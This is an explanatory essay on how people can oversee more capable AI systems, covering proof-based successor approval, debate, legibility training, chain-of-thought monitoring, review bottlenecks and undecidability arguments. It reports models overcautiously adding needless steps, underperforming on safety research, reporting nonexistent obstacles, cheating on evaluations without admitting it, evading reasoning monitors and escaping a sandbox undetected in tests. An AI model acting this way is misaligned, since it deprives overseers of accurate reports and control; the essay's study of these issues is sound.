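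*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses how an AI could have good reason to approve a successor smarter than itself. It reviews work that uses formal proofs as a simplified model of reasoning. In this work, the original AI tries to prove that its successor will take only actions it has first proved safe, rather than examining each action itself. Similarly, a lift inspector can't predict which buttons people will press, but can confirm that the lift won't move with its doors open, whatever they press.

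The general statement helps only if the parent can also show that whatever the successor proves is true. The parent can't show this if both use the same proof system. It would have to prove, for example, that if the system proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2. It can also prove that 1 is not 2, so it could conclude that the system never proves 1 = 2, which means the system is consistent. But Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The simplest remedy is for the parent to approve only successors with a slightly weaker proof system, and for each successor to do the same. If the parent's system can be weakened only 100 times, the line ends after 100 generations.

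Other remedies can make the agents too trusting. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and can prove that its successor will press it if it doesn't. If every agent in the line reasons this way, none of them ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares didn't expect real systems to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, and today's neural networks don't. The result is still a useful warning, because the trouble arises even when everyone knows the goal exactly and every step of reasoning is valid. Developers can only infer a neural network's goal, so they depend much more on checking what it proposes and does.

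### Judging a plan, or judging its result

People can ask to see a system's plan before it acts. This works well when the reviewer knows the facts the plan relies on, but badly when those facts are new to them, as they were for the 11th-century observer of the air conditioner. A reviewer who rejects every plan they can't follow loses much of the benefit of a more capable system. A reviewer who approves such plans because the last fifty went well is relying on the system's record instead of evaluating the plan.

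The system could teach the reviewer the missing facts, but then the reviewer depends on it for the facts as well. This is tolerable when the reviewer can test those facts. The 11th-century observer, for example, could try the machine in one room before installing it in the whole house. Nobody can test a plan this way if it works only once or only at full scale.

Results are often easier to judge than plans. Anyone can add up the length of a route through Sweden without knowing how a computer search found it. But judging the result comes too late if the system has already deleted the only copy of a file or published something that strangers have downloaded. One compromise is to let a system act freely when people can undo its actions and require approval otherwise, though this still depends on predicting which actions people can undo.

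Some results also look normal when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their model GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They built pairs of matched coding tasks, one framed as safety research and the other as work on making AI more capable. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. When the researchers told it to be careful, the gap grew by half.

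A reviewer looking at one of these tasks would have seen mediocre work on a hard problem, because the difference was visible only in the comparison. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and suggested that it may regard the tasks as dubious but not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, people who judged the model by its results would have underestimated its ability to do safety research.

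### Asking the system, and setting two against each other

Asking a system what it did is the simplest way to find out, but its explanations are little use for oversight if they usually fail to admit cheating, even if the omission is innocent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time when researchers asked them about it afterwards. The institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone.

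Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI look for what the first leaves out. The two AIs give opposing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train both to win. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one, so telling the truth would be the best way to win.

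Suppose two AIs debate before a judge who can multiply but can't factor large numbers. If one claims that 8051 is prime, the other can reply "83 × 97", and the judge can check the multiplication. If one claims that 8053 is prime, which is true, the other has no factor to name. The judge gets the right answer in both cases without searching for factors. In the case of 8053, though, the judge is relying on the opponent to be able to find a factor if there is one, and to want to win. If the debaters shared a blind spot or cooperated, they could leave a false claim standing.

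If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, as in an interactive proof. Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, it was more excited about this direction than any other. The team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could show how a weak but trustworthy judge might force a powerful, untrusted AI to tell the truth. But the question must first be stated mathematically. Aaronson asks how anyone would write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as a formula, and suggests that this may be 90% of the problem.

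Experiments with ordinary questions are somewhat encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to a question about a long text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But these debaters knew more than the judges mainly because they had read the text, and they could quote it. An AI that reasons better than its judge is a harder case.

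*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker than the system. It measures the gap in ability with Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a player 400 points behind is expected to score about 9%. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of bluffing about secret roles) and 10.0% for a game about backdoors planted in code. The rates fell further as the systems became stronger.

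Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this on school-level mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to judge. They then trained a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, while a larger model learned to write two kinds of solution that the small model would rate as correct, honest ones that were right and deceptive ones that were wrong. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the honest solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones.

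The method therefore made either good solutions clearer or bad ones more convincing, depending on what the developers rewarded. The models trained for clarity also improved at the problems only about half as much as those trained for correctness alone. These experiments on debate and clarity used models far weaker than those of late 2026 and questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence of how well a person would judge a present-day system on an unsettled question.

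### Reading what a model writes while it works

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can read these steps for signs of trouble. Like a student's rough work, they are informative because a long calculation is hard to do without writing some of it down. In July 2025 about forty researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, called this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to report on how readable their models' reasoning remained. By September 2026, safety researchers were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

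Developers can make a model's written reasoning unreliable as a source of information. If they penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google considers reading its models' reasoning one of its most effective safety techniques. To preserve it, the company avoids training its models directly against its monitors. Developers who want the reasoning to stay informative must therefore sometimes leave evidence of bad behaviour alone in training and address the behaviour in other ways. Even so, Google's model Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, although it then does worse on hard tasks.

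Reasoning can also become less informative without any such penalty. The UK AI Security Institute calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening in the models the institute tested before release, some faster than expected.

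One of these properties is the need to write things down. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models that the institute had tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a 40-minute problem is small compared with a task that takes a skilled person days. Long tasks should still leave written traces, but models can now do more work without leaving any.

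Oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning also depends on whether the model can shape that reasoning on request. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a study in early 2026 tested whether models could follow instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the slip, and then used it four more times. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either.

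The reassurance lasted only a few months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, on reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for OpenAI's previous model and 1.7% for the one before that. The tests measure what models do when instructed, and the institute has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. It also found that models struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

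Researchers don't agree on the causes. The study from early 2026 found that one common kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers a computer can verify, reduced this ability more than tenfold. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning can increase this ability, as can training on text that other models wrote. They also find that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. They describe both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect larger and more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

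OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The model may have behaved better, or its monitors may have detected less, and the number of warnings isn't enough to tell which.

People can also watch a model's actions and ignore its reasoning. The institute tested this in simulations where a model tried to get out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked only what it did. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to take part in 64% of the runs. Counting those refusals, at most about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected success. A model the institute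 tested more recently succeeded undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions.

The result is stronger evidence about the monitor than about how Claude Mythos 5.2 would behave in normal use, where its safeguards would be on. In one set of trials before release, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a system behaves elsewhere if the system suspects it is being tested.

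Six months earlier, the institute had published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews. It describes oversight as auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating after an incident. All three involve reading the model's written reasoning, so all three suffer when that reasoning becomes less informative. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends towards less informative reasoning will reverse by themselves. Researchers are also trying to read models' internal activity as further evidence, which is difficult with any neural network.

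### Keeping up

A person may have to judge a system's work in less time than they would need to understand it. Suppose an AI agent writes a change to a program in ten minutes and a reviewer needs two hours to read it carefully. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer can check four changes, which the agent wrote in 40 minutes. If the agent worked round the clock, checking all its changes would take 36 reviewers. In Aaronson's terms k is only 12, and the reviewers could understand the code, but few companies would pay for that many.

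*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that developers later undid didn't rise. This suggests that producing more code with AI need not make each change worse. But with twice as many changes and the same share undone, the firm had twice as many to undo. Developers also undo only the changes whose faults they notice, so a change with an undiscovered flaw counts as a success.

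AI companies face the same problem with their own agents, and here a missed flaw may affect the systems that train and test the next model. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI used public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to work out how a typical leading developer operates. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that an AI monitor reviews about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. In both cases, a warning may come after someone has accepted the code.

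An agent usually hands over its code with a description of what it did and why, and human reviewers tend to read the code through that description. Over months, agents' code and tests also pile up in the company's files, and reviewers come to judge what is normal by them. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests that people rely on to catch it can have the same blind spot.

The usual answer is to have AI systems check other AI systems, and sometimes there is no alternative. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was one of three outside investigators of an incident in which about 12,000 AI agents acted together faster than people could follow. Greenblatt said afterwards that the amount of data made it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI. But people then have to trust the monitoring AI. When a company starts using a new model, the old monitor keeps judging it by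 how the previous model behaved until someone updates the monitor's rules, so supervision is weakest when people know the new model least.

Checking at machine speed works best where the checker is simple and the rules are exact, as with the Riemann proof. A monitor judging whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious has no exact rules to apply.

### Does undecidability rule out oversight?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no checker could ever be good enough. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in a sealed simulation and harms people if T ever stops. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program ever stops. It follows from Turing's work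 in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that sometimes answers "can't tell" and is otherwise right is still possible. A company could refuse to run anything that such a checker doesn't clear. It would reject some harmless programs, perhaps many, but never run a harmful one. The proof also doesn't cover programs that always stop after a fixed number of steps. If the limit is a million steps, one can in principle run a copy of the program in isolation for that long and see what it does with a given input, although this takes as long as running the program itself.

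A similar theorem, known for decades, shows that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But Lean can check any proof that someone supplies, because the author has already put the argument in a form that can be checked. AI systems could be checked in a similar way if developers had to supply evidence of safety with each system, so that nobody had to judge an arbitrary program from scratch. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that engineers already work this way with calculators.

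The drawback is that a developer may build only what they can show to be safe, and today nobody can show this for a large neural network. It can be too hard to determine everything that even the 331-neuron network from the discussion of reading weights might ever output. "Harm" is also much vaguer than "stops", so a developer who wanted to prove a system harmless would first have to define harm, which is Aaronson's 90% of the problem.

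People can prove narrower things about a simple program that checks the network's actions before they take effect, such as one that rejects illegal chess moves. If an AI system pays a company's bills, a few lines of ordinary code could block any payment above £1,000 until a person approves it. An auditor could read those lines in a minute and be sure of the limit without understanding the network, provided that the network has no other way to move the money and can't change the code. The limit would not stop smaller payments to the wrong supplier.
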